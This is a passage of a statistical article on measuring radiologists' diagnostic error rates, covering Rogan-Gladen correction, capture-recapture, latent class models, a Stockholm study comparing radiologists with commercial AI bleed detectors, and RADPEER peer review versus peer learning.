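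The two errors can also cancel out. With a specificity of 99.5%, the second reader would raise 47 false alarms and find 30 real misses, for a total of 77 discrepancies. That is close to the true total of 75 misses, but most of the cases on the hospital's list would be normal and 45 real misses would not be on it.

Reporting kappa instead of a count doesn't solve the problem, because kappa tends to fall when a condition is very rare or very common, even if the readers' error rates stay the same (Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*). If the two readers in the example made independent mistakes, kappa would be 0.75 when half the examinations were abnormal, 0.64 when 5% were and 0.32 when 1% were. Walter and Irwig recommend estimating the error rates directly where possible.

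### Correcting for known error rates

If the hospital knows the second reader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the number of examinations he flagged. He flags some examinations because they are abnormal and others by mistake:

share flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

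Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. In the example, the second reader flags 2.70% of the 9,480 examinations. The formula gives (0.0270 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.79%, which is 75 examinations. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the reader is as likely to flag a normal examination as an abnormal one, and the formula can't be used because its denominator is zero.

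The correction works in the example because the inputs are exactly right, but small errors in the specificity would change the estimate greatly. If the hospital believed that the second reader's specificity was 98.5% instead of 98%, it would estimate 128 misses. If it believed 97.5%, it would estimate 21, and at 97% the estimate would be negative. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 85% instead of 90% gives 80 misses, and assuming 95% gives 71. Walter and Irwig note that specificity is usually the bigger source of bias in such estimates.

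Measuring a specificity of about 98% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 3,000 examinations known to be normal. Even then, readers may behave differently in a test than in the clinic. Evans and colleagues measured overcall rates in the clinic and in the laboratory that differed by seven percentage points, perhaps by chance. That difference is 14 times the half-point error that would ruin the estimate here. Even with perfectly known inputs and 75 true misses, chance would make repeated audits of this size give estimates mostly between about 44 and 106.

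The sensitivity in the formula must be the second reader's sensitivity for abnormalities that the first reader missed, which may be far below his overall sensitivity. If he catches 40% of those abnormalities but the hospital enters 90%, the corrected estimate is 32 misses. Entering 40% gives 75 again, but the hospital could only know the 40% if it already knew what the first reader missed.

### Estimating the reviewers' errors from their disagreements

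When nobody has measured the reviewers' error rates, a hospital can try to infer them from how often the reviewers disagree with one another. One method for doing this is BIRAR (Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate). Its developers tested it in 2024 in a computer simulation in which they had set the true error rate.

In one simulation, 100 radiologists graded a single condition as 0, 1 or 2, as a radiologist might grade a knee ligament as intact, partly torn or completely torn. Half of the examinations were normal. Each radiologist gave the wrong grade in 17% of examinations, counting misses, overcalls and wrong degrees of severity. A third of the reviewers were wrong 13% of the time, a third 17% and a third 22%.

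| Method | Examinations per radiologist | Reviews in total | Median difference from the true 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 9,000 | +9.4 points |
| Majority of three reviewers | 30 | 9,000 | +2.9 points |
| Majority of three reviewers | 90 | 27,000 | +3.2 points |
| BIRAR | 81, plus 300 shared examinations with three reviewers each | 9,000 | −0.6 points |

With a single reviewer, a radiologist who is wrong 17% of the time appears to be wrong about 26% of the time, because every mistake by the reviewer counts against the radiologist. Tripling the number of reviews didn't help, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not this bias. A majority vote among three reviewers removes most of these mistakes, but two of the three are sometimes wrong together.

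BIRAR starts with the 300 examinations that three reviewers have each read. It uses the pattern of agreement among the three to estimate how likely each kind of discrepancy is to be a real error. Suppose the first radiologist reported grade 0 and the reviewer says grade 1. In the simulation, there was a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the radiologist was right, and a 6% chance that both were wrong and the correct grade was 2. A single reviewer then checks the remaining examinations, and each discrepancy of this kind adds 0.66 instead of 1 to the radiologist's error count.

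This is a sensible way to treat a disagreement, and it still worked well when the developers made all the reviewers less accurate than the radiologists they were reviewing. The single reviewer's estimate was then 15.1 points too high, the majority vote's 5.1 and BIRAR's 1.2. But the simulation was an easier test than a hospital would be. Each grade had fixed probabilities of error, and apparently no torn ligament was harder to see than another, so reviewers had no particular reason to miss the same tears as the radiologist. Real reviewers do have such a reason, and no method that learns only from their disagreements can detect an error they all share.

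Another assumption, that all 100 radiologists had exactly the same error rate, makes BIRAR look better than it should. Its estimates varied about 31% less than those of a flawless reviewer who checked 90 examinations per radiologist, even though BIRAR's reviewers make mistakes. This is probably because BIRAR uses the same probabilities for everyone, which pulls each estimate towards the group average. That does no harm when all radiologists have the same error rate, but with real radiologists it would probably make the worst look better than they are, and the developers intend BIRAR partly for finding the worst.

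The developers chose their error rates and prevalence to resemble a set of 33,989 real examinations, but they didn't test BIRAR on real peer reviews, where the true error rate would be unknown. They acknowledge that a hospital would need separate probabilities for each condition, and would need new ones whenever its reviewers changed much. They also have a commercial interest in the method, since all seven declared that they work for Covera Health and hold equity or stock in it, and the company has a patent application pending.

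### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a way of counting fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish carry a mark. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Two readers can stand in for the two catches. Call the number of abnormal examinations that the first reader found n1, the number that the second reader found n2, and the number that both found m. If the readers' misses are independent, the second reader should find the same share of the first reader's cases as of all abnormal cases:

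m / n1 = n2 / N

so the total number of abnormal cases is

N = n1 × n2 / m

The two equally skilled colleagues who read 1,000 chest X-rays each found 70 abnormal films, 49 of them the same. The formula gives the correct number of abnormal films, 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. The number both missed is the number only the first reader found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found, or 21 × 21 / 49 = 9 here. *Legionnaires’ disease* gives the formula in this form and applies it to two sources of case reports in Belgium.

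Walter and Irwig credit Goldberg and Wittes (1978) with describing its use in screening, for example to estimate the number of early breast cancers from mammography and physical examination results. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, the formula does not require the readers' sensitivities. But Goldberg and Wittes had to assume that neither method produced false positives. If the two colleagues each left their 18 overcalls in the count, they would estimate about 157 abnormal films instead of 100. In practice, doctors first have to confirm the findings, for example by biopsy. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) covers this situation, where disease status is known only for people with a positive test.

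*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* combined two French databases to estimate how many hospital patients had this injury, and it lists the method's other conditions. The population must not change between the two counts, the sources must use the same definition of a case, and researchers must be able to tell which cases appear in both. Two radiologists reading the same images can usually meet these conditions, but the remaining one, independence, is much harder to meet.

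Suppose that 50 of the 100 abnormal films are easy and each colleague finds 95% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each finds 45%. Each colleague still finds 70 films on average, and neither knows what the other reported. But they now have about 55 films in common instead of 49, because both find nearly all the easy ones. The formula therefore estimates that there are 89 abnormal films and that about four were missed by both colleagues, when the true numbers are 100 and about 15.

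Shared difficulty always pushes the estimate in this direction because it increases the overlap between the readers, which makes it look as if there is little left to find. The opposite can happen if the readers have different strengths. If one colleague found 95% of one half and 45% of the other, and the second colleague did the reverse, the formula would give about 115. But two radiologists with similar training looking at the same image are more likely to share weaknesses. Yerushalmy's tuberculosis films were a similar mix of obvious and doubtful cases.

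In the Norwegian screening programme, both radiologists flagged 2,327 cancers and only one of them flagged another 697, so the formula estimates that both missed at most 52. However, 735 interval cancers followed two negative readings. If more than about 7% of these were already visible at screening, the estimate is too low.

### The Stockholm brain scans

The counts alone don't show how many of the 735 cancers in the Norwegian data were visible. A study of bleeding in the brain comes closer to a direct test, because three AI systems also analyzed the images and detected some bleeds that both radiologists had missed. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, collected consecutive emergency head CT scans from a Stockholm hospital between August and December 2022, of which 3,902 were usable. The radiologist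 on call, usually a trainee, had reported each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days.

A general radiologist reviewed the 385 scans that either radiologist or any of the three systems had flagged, or for which a radiologist's report was inconclusive. He referred any he was unsure about to a neuroradiologist. They confirmed a bleed in 176 scans and ruled it out in 209. The first reader had reported a bleed in 152 of the 176, and the second reader in 168.

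A raw count would have been badly wrong here too. The system that found the fewest of the first reader's misses detected three of the 24 and produced 94 false positives overall. The best system, made by Aidoc, detected 17 of the 24 and produced 39 false positives.

The second reader found 168 bleeds, including all 152 that the first reader had found. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 152 × 168 / 152 = 168, which implies that the two radiologists together missed none. However, the AI systems found eight more bleeds that both radiologists had missed.

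If the two radiologists' misses had been unrelated, the chance that all eight of the second reader's misses would be among the first reader's 24 would have been about one in 26 million. Some of the overlap must come from bleeds that were hard for both readers to see, since most of the missed bleeds were very small, shallow ones over the top of the brain. But the second reader may also have seen the first report. Järlevi and colleagues don't say whether this happened, but they describe the second reading as part of the hospital's normal workflow and its outcome as "the results after double reading", which suggests that the second reader was checking the first report. If a second reader sees the first report and accepts all its correct findings, the second reader's findings will always include all of the first reader's. The formula then returns the second reader's own count, however many bleeds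 both have missed.

The AI systems had no access to the reports, so pairing one of them with a radiologist removes that problem:

| Pair | Bleeds found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second reader | 152 and 168 | 152 | 168 |
| First reader and Aidoc | 152 and 159 | 142 | 170 |
| Second reader and Aidoc | 168 and 159 | 153 | 175 |
| First reader and an unnamed system, "AI-B" | 152 and 112 | 109 | 156 |

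All four estimates fall short of 176. The first reader and Aidoc found 169 bleeds between them, and the formula predicts that they both missed about one more, but they missed at least seven. The estimate using AI-B is much further off, at 156, which would put the first reader's sensitivity at 97% instead of 86%. In theory, a second reader's low sensitivity makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The estimate is biased here because AI-B found mainly the bleeds that were easy to find. It detected 72% of those that the first reader had reported but only 13% of those that the first reader had missed.

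Aidoc detected 93% of the bleeds that the first reader had reported and 71% of those that the first reader had missed. Järlevi and colleagues argue that radiologists and AI can catch each other's mistakes because they often make different ones, and Aidoc did catch most of the first reader's misses, which is useful to patients. But the two missed the same bleeds more often than chance would predict, and anyone who uses AI to audit signed reports has to expect this overlap.

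The true total may also be higher than 176, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three systems had called negative. The researchers think the risk that these scans contain a clinically significant bleed is minimal. They may be right, but the eight extra bleeds were found only because an AI system flagged them.

### Latent class models

Capture-recapture needs confirmed findings. Without a biopsy or a trusted panel to confirm them, researchers can use a latent class model. It assumes that patients fall into two classes, usually those with the condition and those without it. Each patient's true class is latent, or hidden, so the model estimates it together with the readers' error rates.

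The number of readers matters because the data must supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With two readers there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. The results fall into four groups (both positive, both negative and two kinds of disagreement), but the group counts must add up to the number of patients, so only three are independent. Goldberg and Wittes reduced the unknowns to three by setting both specificities to 100%. Alternatively, the same two readers can examine two populations with different prevalences, which gives six independent numbers for six unknowns, provided that the readers' error rates are the same in both. Three readers and one population give seven of each, so the model needs no restrictions beyond conditional independence.

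Walter and Irwig illustrate this with the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. All three called 1,513 of the men negative and 34 positive, and they disagreed about the other 145. Walter and Irwig first used the majority opinion on each man to roughly estimate each reader's error rates. A computer then adjusted the estimates until they fitted the observed pattern of agreement as closely as possible.

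The model's estimates of the three readers' miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%. Treating the majority opinion as correct would have given only 15%, 25% and 16%, because a man whose thickening only one reader noticed would count as healthy. The model's estimates are very imprecise. Fewer than 100 of the men had thickened pleura according to the model, and the 95% confidence interval for the first reader's miss rate runs from about 2% to 45%.

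The model's estimates also imply that only about two of the 1,513 men whom all three readers called negative really had thickened pleura. That number comes from assuming conditional independence, not from a second look at the films. If some thickening is too faint for any of the three readers to see, the true number would be higher and all three estimated miss rates would be too low. The same assumption affects the comparison between readers. The reader with the 36% miss rate may be less skilled, but the results would look similar if the other two tended to make the same mistakes and so confirmed each other.

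*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes conditional independence as a questionable assumption in many practical situations. Pepe and Janes are blunter in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they write that without it the estimates "clearly have no basis". They had data that show how wrong the estimates can be. In their example, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a reference standard showed who really had a hearing impairment. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, sets the model's estimates beside the rates measured against that standard:

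| Hearing test | Miss rate, measured | Miss rate, model | False positive rate, measured | False positive rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 40% | 13% |
| 2 | 38% | 24% | 36% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 54% | 31% |

All six estimates are too low, some by more than half. Spencer shows that we should expect this under fairly general conditions. The calculation uses only the test results, and in effect it divides people into the two groups that make the tests look as accurate as possible. If all three tests tend to be wrong about the same people, the calculation puts those people in the wrong group, and the tests appear to have been right about them.

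Three readers can't reveal the problem, because the model has as many unknowns as there are numbers to fit, which leaves none to test it. Four readers provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so statisticians can check whether the model fits. They can also replace conditional independence with a more realistic assumption about how the mistakes are related. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the estimated error rates depend on which assumption the statistician picks. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, the data can almost never show which assumption is correct.

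According to the same summary, Albert and Dodd later found that establishing the true status of even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates hardly depend on the choice of assumption. For the Stockholm scans, this would mean having experts reread a random sample of the 3,517 that everyone had called negative. If they reread 500 and found no bleeds, they could rule out 20 or more missed bleeds among the 3,517 with 95% confidence. To rule out eight or more, they would have to reread about 1,100 and again find none. Even then, the result would cover only bleeds that those experts could see, so a later scan or the patient's subsequent illness would be a better check than rereading.

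## Peer review programmes that score discrepancies

Many hospitals rely on peer review, in which radiologists score a sample of their colleagues' earlier reports. Hospitals would learn most about their radiologists by comparing every report with what later happened to the patient, but this is too slow and expensive to do routinely. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, has run the best-known peer review programme, RADPEER, since 2002. By 2013 more than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of those in the country, had taken part, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013).

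### One case through RADPEER

Suppose a man has a chest CT for a persistent cough, and the radiologist sees a tumour in his lung. He also had a chest CT a year ago, so she opens it to check whether the tumour has grown. There is a small spot in the same place, but her colleague's report describes the lungs as clear. She would have done all of this anyway. Under the rules in ACR's *RADPEER*, it becomes a peer review when she gives the old report a score. She has five to choose from, and ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples of each discrepancy:

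| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | – |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically | An old, healed fracture that shows on only one view |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter clinically | An early lung cancer seen on a chest CT in retrospect |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, unlikely to matter clinically | A 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT |
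| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, likely to matter clinically | A small subdural haematoma (a bleed just under the skull) on a brain CT |

She would probably give a 2b, but she could defend a 3b if she thinks most radiologists would have noticed the spot. The boundary is not obvious even in ACR's own examples, where a small subdural haematoma is a 3b, but a 2b if it lies around the tentorium, the membrane above the cerebellum. She also has to judge how visible the spot was a year ago while knowing that it was a tumour.

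Before her score goes to ACR, the department's chair or quality committee looks at the case and can change the score. The software holds every 2b, 3a and 3b for this review but sends scores of 1 and 2a straight through. The committee can therefore correct a reviewer who was too harsh, but nobody checks one who also overlooked the spot, or who saw it and gave a 1 to spare a colleague.

ACR then pools the scores. Each record identifies the department and both radiologists by number, and ACR doesn't know which radiologist a number stands for. According to ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, the record also gives the type of scan and the score, and can include the body region and whether the problem was in perception, interpretation or communication. Scores cover both overcalls and misses, and only the free-text comments could show which occurred. When the reviewer agreed with the report, the record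 doesn't show whether the patient had an abnormality. RADPEER can therefore measure how often colleagues disagree with a report, but not what share of abnormalities radiologists miss.

Radiologists originally filled in paper cards, and Diagnostic Imaging reported a switch to electronic forms in August 2005. The scale originally had four points. A 2 meant a difficult diagnosis, a 3 one that radiologists should make most of the time, and a 4 one they should make almost every time. Goldberg-Stein and colleagues explain in the programme's 2017 white paper that reviewers could misread the scale and might give a 2 to praise a colleague for a difficult catch, or a 3 to a correct report because the diagnosis had been easy. ACR addressed this in a 2009 revision and later dropped the fourth point.

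Most published rates come from the four-point scale, on which researchers usually call a score of 3 or 4 "clinically significant". The term is misleading because these scores measured how obvious the mistake was, not how much it mattered to the patient. In the 2013 study, the ten "clinically significant" discrepancies included an old fracture of the spine, a stable calcified spot on a shoulder blade and a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at the base, a harmless variant in many people). On the present scale, a reviewer could reasonably give some of these a 3a.

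### Internal and external rates

The 2013 study was a pilot at a large outpatient practice in Edmonton, Canada. Its designers wanted to stop radiologists from choosing which reports to review. Software therefore picked patients at random from those with new scans awaiting a report, then looked for an earlier scan of the same type. Each reviewer had a target of four to ten reviews a day. Reviewers scored 1,705 reports and found discrepancies in 12 (0.7%), ten of which were misses.

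*Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016) gives results for the full programme, in which 66 radiologists reviewed 29,044 reports. They found discrepancies in 0.69% of the reports and clinically significant discrepancies in 0.42%. Three quarters of the disagreements were missed diagnoses. In an anonymous survey, 90% of the radiologists said the scores they had received were appropriate, which is not surprising because almost all the scores were favourable.

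Merritt and Baram-Clothier (2010), in *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, report that an outside panel of experienced academic radiologists found significant errors in 3.5% of more than 12,600 randomly selected interpretations by 42 radiologists in five group practices. They say this is up to ten times the rate that colleagues report through RADPEER. Siegle and colleagues (1998) reported the 4.4% rate from six community hospitals that is one of the sources of the familiar 3–5% figure. Harvey and colleagues (2016) had groups of radiologists review reports together and agree on a verdict, and found discrepancies in 2.7%.

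| Reviewers | All discrepancies | Clinically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, outpatient practice (O'Keeffe and colleagues) | 0.69% | 0.42% |
| Colleagues, other published studies using the RADPEER scale | 2.9–4.4% | 0.2–3.0% |
| Groups of radiologists (Harvey and colleagues) | 2.7% | – |
| Quality team (Siegle and colleagues) | 4.4% | – |
| Outside panel (Merritt and Baram-Clothier) | – | 3.5% |

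The outside panel's 3.5% is about eight times the outpatient practice's 0.42%, but only slightly above the 3.0% internal rate at the top of the literature range given in the Edmonton pilot paper. "Up to ten times" is therefore true only of the lowest internal rates and does not fairly describe RADPEER as a whole.

There are also reasons to be careful with the 3.5%. The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education carried out the external reviews and published the abstract on its own website, so it has an interest in concluding that external review is more objective. We don't know why these five practices had an external review, and if they had a known problem, their rates would be higher than most. The panel also used its own scale, which counts a "miss of apparent finding" as significant, but a finding that is apparent to an academic specialist may not be apparent to a general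 radiologist.

### Why colleagues find so few errors

Reviewers in these programmes see the original report, and second readers who have seen the first report tend to report fewer discrepancies. This probably accounts for much of the gap between peer review and blinded research. It's a weaker explanation for the gap between colleagues and outside reviewers, because the outside panel presumably read the original reports too.

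RADPEER reviewers also have a newer scan, on which a missed tumour has often grown. That should help them find more errors than a reviewer who sees only the old images, which is another reason to doubt the rate of 0.42%.

A second common explanation is that radiologists don't like to criticise people they work with. For *Peerless Review*, Orenstein interviewed Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of radiology quality at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts. There, 99% of RADPEER scores were 1s. Reviewers could see whose report they were scoring, and Broder thought they were not being honest. Many radiologists were extremely anxious about any score other than a 1, although the department didn't use the scores for anything.

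Broder has a stake in her account because she replaced the system, but some documentary evidence supports it. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites a study of reviewers' comments beside scores of 1. Some comments criticised the report and would have justified a 2. The Edmonton reviewers may also have given a 1 where a 2 was justified, since they gave a 2 to only 0.1% of reports, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% elsewhere. This suggests that reviewers hide minor disagreements, but doesn't show that they hide serious ones.

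The same paper cites a RADPEER analysis in which the rate of disagreement fell by 0.5% for every ten additional radiologists in a practice. If reluctance to criticise friends were the main problem, we might expect the rate to rise, because people in large practices know each other less well. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since large practices differ from small ones in many other ways. A department could test the explanation directly by hiding the colleague's name from half of its reviewers, chosen at random.

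Radiologists who are short of time might also skip difficult cases. At Lahey they could close a case the computer had picked, and many did so if it was too hard or contained a mistake they felt uncomfortable reviewing. Some programmes let radiologists choose the cases themselves. Diagnostic Imaging described one in 2014, at the practice of a Pennsylvania radiologist named Pyatt.

Skipped cases can't explain the low rate at the Canadian practice, though. In the pilot, reviewers skipped 24% of their assigned cases, and one reviewer skipped 74%. In the full programme they skipped only 7% (2,249 cases), yet the discrepancy rate did not rise. A true significant-error rate of 3.5% would require about 970 of those 2,249 reports, or 43%, to contain a significant error. Reviewers may still have hurried through the cases they did review, but no one measured how long they looked at the images.

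The evidence is better for differences in case mix. The Edmonton pilot included no CT or MRI scans, and its reviewers found no discrepancies in mammograms, most of which are screening examinations of healthy women. Merritt and Baram-Clothier found the lowest error rates in ultrasound and ordinary X-rays and the highest in scans of the body and brain. RADPEER's data show a similar pattern. A score of 2 was also less common in community practices than in academic hospitals, by 1.5% on average.

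Case mix alone may not explain the eightfold difference. Colleagues in the pilot found significant discrepancies in 0.7% of ordinary X-rays, which are comparatively easy examinations, but none of the five practices that the outside panel reviewed had an overall error rate below 2.5%. I expect some under-reporting as well, but these studies can't show how much. The obvious way to find out is to give outside reviewers a random sample of the reports that colleagues scored as 1. A statistical correction such as BIRAR can't replace this check, because it relies on reviewers recording the disagreements they notice.

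RADPEER also never reviews the report of a patient who doesn't come back for another scan of the same area. Some of these patients are healthy, but others may have gone to a different hospital or died, possibly because of something the radiologist missed.

### How many reviews it takes to compare two radiologists

Departments want peer review to show which radiologists make too many mistakes, and for this they need many more reviews than most of them collect. Suppose one radiologist makes significant errors in 3% of reports and another in 6%. A department wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one between two equally good radiologists. The usual formula for the number of reviews per radiologist is

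n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the two error rates. With 3% and 6%, this gives about 750 reviews of each radiologist, all by reviewers who never make a mistake. If the department already knew that the acceptable rate was exactly 3% and wanted to test one radiologist against it, about 320 would be enough.

The outside panel reviewed 200 to 300 cases per radiologist. In 300 reviews, a radiologist with a true error rate of 3% could have from about 4 to 15 errors by chance, and one with a rate of 6% from about 10 to 26, so a radiologist with 12 errors could have either rate. The 42 radiologists' measured rates ranged from below 1% to above 7%, but if they had all had a true rate of 3.5%, we would still expect measured rates from roughly 1.5% to 6%. Some of the differences were probably real, but a ranking would have mostly reflected chance.

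The 66 radiologists in the Canadian programme had an average of 440 reviews each, but colleagues recorded only about three discrepancies per radiologist, of which fewer than two were clinically significant. If colleagues record only one significant error in eight, the radiologists with true error rates of 3% and 6% will appear to have rates of 0.375% and 0.75%, and it will take about 6,200 reviews of each to tell them apart. At Lahey's rate of two reviews a day, that would take about 14 years, compared with a little under two years for the 750 reviews needed if colleagues recorded every significant error.

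ACR requires score-based programmes to give statistics for each doctor by type of scan, which makes the problem worse by splitting the data. If a radiologist with a 3% error rate had 440 reviews spread evenly over four types of scan, even a perfect reviewer would find only about three errors in the 110 reviews of each type.

The 29,044 reviews are enough to estimate the discrepancy rate precisely for the practice as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60% to 0.79%. This rate measures how often colleagues record a disagreement, not how often radiologists are wrong.

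### Peer learning

Many departments have stopped trying to calculate a discrepancy rate. Under an approach called peer learning, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, without scoring them. These include mistakes and "great calls", which are findings that a colleague might easily have missed. Someone tells the radiologist who wrote the report about the submission, and the department discusses the most useful cases at a conference without naming anyone.

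Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, argue that the older system tried to make radiologists both judges and coaches of one another, and that people don't share their mistakes with a judge. In their experience, meetings about scored cases turned into arguments over the score, leaving little time to discuss why the mistake had happened. They also think the scores give a false impression of accuracy. This seems right. For example, specialists who scored the same 25 discrepancies agreed only a little more often than chance would predict.

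They also object to random sampling, which they found rarely turns up serious errors. These are more often discovered when a referring doctor asks a question, a pathology result contradicts the report or someone compares an old scan with a new one. We'd expect this when errors are rare. If 3% of reports contain a significant error, a perfect reviewer has to read about 33 to find one, and at the rate that O'Keeffe and colleagues recorded, a reviewer has to read about 240. A radiologist who submits a mistake she has already come across doesn't have to read any extra reports.

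Lahey's radiologists reported 64 discrepancies in ten months of RADPEER. In ten months of peer learning, they submitted 488, along with 396 great calls. The RADPEER discrepancies came from a sample of reports, whereas the peer learning submissions could come from anything the department had read, so the larger count does not mean that RADPEER had understated the error rate by a factor of eight.

Peer learning can't produce an error rate, because radiologists submit whichever cases they find instructive, and nobody knows how many reports they looked at to find them. The number of submissions also depends on trust. Donnelly and colleagues saw it rise in all four of their programmes as people grew more comfortable, and they consider this a success. A department with 500 submissions may be making more mistakes than one with 50, or it may just be more open about them.

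Donnelly and colleagues accept that they can no longer compare error rates between radiologists, but say that the old rates were too unreliable to be worth using. Given the sample sizes above, I think they are right about comparing individuals, but a department could still estimate its overall rate by having outside specialists read a random sample blind. The four authors disagree about whether to keep some random review. Some think it helps find problems that rarely prompt a complaint, such as bad recommendations for follow-up.

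It also becomes difficult to know whether peer learning works, because a department with no error rate or other measure of accuracy can't tell whether its conferences are helping radiologists miss fewer findings. In a 2021 interview with the ACR Bulletin, Goldberg-Stein said the ACR's main complaint about scoring was that nobody had shown that it improved radiologists' performance or measured it validly. Four years earlier, she had been the first author of the white paper that revised the scores. Donnelly and colleagues supported peer learning with their experience and staff surveys, but they offered no numerical evidence for it either.

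Donnelly and colleagues want hospitals to deal with dangerously bad doctors outside peer learning, through an investigation triggered by complaints, bad outcomes or an unusual number of misses. This protects open discussion at the conferences, but it depends on someone noticing the misses.

### Accreditation and RADPEER QI

ACR also accredits imaging facilities, and it requires them to check the quality of their doctors' work. This rule covers CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear medicine but not mammography. Until 2021, facilities had to use scored peer review. Since then they have had two options:

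| | Score-based peer review | Peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| How the facility finds cases | Random selection that represents each doctor's actual work | Routine work, conferences, incident reports and other sources, instead of random selection |
| What reviewers do | A second doctor reads the study and grades agreement with the report | Radiologists discuss discrepancies and great calls |
| What the facility documents | Statistics for each doctor and for the facility, by type of scan | Number of cases submitted, share of radiologists who met their participation targets, and improvements made |
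| Use in judging individual doctors | The facility must have a policy for acting on significant discrepancies | The facility must keep the cases out of performance evaluations |

A facility that chooses peer learning sets its own targets. ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs* say there is no minimum number of activities and a facility doesn't need approval to switch. It can also run both systems, as long as it keeps them clearly separate. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the federal agency that runs Medicare require hospitals to evaluate their doctors, but neither requires scored peer review. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that hospitals meet the Joint Commission's requirement with measures of participation, such as how many learning conferences a radiologist attended. A radiology department can therefore satisfy all of these bodies without estimating how often its radiologists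 miss something.

Large institutions have switched to peer learning. The Cleveland Clinic did so across its entire radiology enterprise, according to the American Osteopathic Association's *AOCR Diagnostic Excellence in Action* (2025). In a 2026 interview with ACR, Ben Wandtke, the new chair of its quality and safety commission, praised peer learning for making review more collaborative. But he said his first priority was improving how radiology measures its performance, and that good organisations must be able to demonstrate their quality. He hopes AI tools will make the data cheaper to collect.

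ACR has announced a replacement for RADPEER called RADPEER QI, which combines scored review with tools for tracking learning cases and organising conferences. In early July 2026, ACR's *RADPEER QI* page still listed it as "Launching this summer", and it is unclear whether it has launched since. Departments that use both the scoring and the learning tools will have to keep learning cases out of performance evaluations even though the scores are on the same platform. Radiologists who worried about who could see their RADPEER scores may need convincing that the learning cases will be kept separate.

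## Reviewing earlier images after a diagnosis, and hindsight bias

A RADPEER reviewer who opens last year's scan because this year's shows a tumour knows about a diagnosis that the original reader could not have known about. Screening programmes deliberately have radiologists review images with this knowledge. When a woman develops breast cancer soon after a clear mammogram, they go back to that mammogram and look for the tumour. This can uncover tumours that two readers missed, such as any among the 735 Norwegian women who developed an interval cancer after two negative readings. But a tumour is easier to see when you know it is there. People who know an outcome also tend to overestimate how easy it was to see or predict, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

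### Classifying an interval cancer

Suppose a woman has a negative mammogram in March 2024 and finds a lump in May 2025, ten months before her next screening. Her hospital takes a new mammogram, the diagnostic mammogram, and a biopsy confirms cancer. The screening programme then retrieves the 2024 images. One or more experienced radiologists compare them with the diagnostic mammogram and choose a category. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe the usual ones:

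| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True interval cancer | Not visible on the screening mammogram, but visible on the diagnostic one |
| Occult cancer | Not visible on either |
| Minimal signs | A subtle abnormality on the screening mammogram that probably would not justify recalling the woman |
| Missed (false negative) | Visible on the screening mammogram, but the radiologists overlooked or misjudged it |

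In the studies that Houssami and Hunter collected, reviewers classed between 13.6% and 35% of interval cancers as missed, and in most studies the share was 20–25%. In *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening*, Hovda, Hoff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,010 interval cancers from the Norwegian programme. They could see the diagnostic images during the review, and they classed 24% of the cancers as missed, 28% as minimal signs and 48% as true or occult.

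If 24% of the 735 cancers were also plainly visible, both radiologists missed about 176 visible cancers, more than three times the capture-recapture estimate. The plainly visible share of the 735 may be lower than 24%, because the 1,010 cancers include some diagnosed after an earlier suspicion was dismissed.

The 24% is a share of interval cancers, not a miss rate in the usual sense. The Norwegian programme found 3,024 cancers at screening and recorded 911 interval cancers. If 24% of the 911 were visible at screening, the radiologists missed about 219 of 3,243 visible cancers, or 7%. Even this leaves out slow-growing tumours that were visible but missed at one screening and found at the next.

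Programmes also define "missed" and "minimal signs" differently. In one Italian study, three radiologists read the old mammograms mixed with normal ones. A cancer counted as missed if more than one of them would have recalled the woman, and as minimal signs if only one would have. In Norway, Hovda and colleagues decided together whether the findings were "obvious". The same mammogram could easily get different labels under these two methods.

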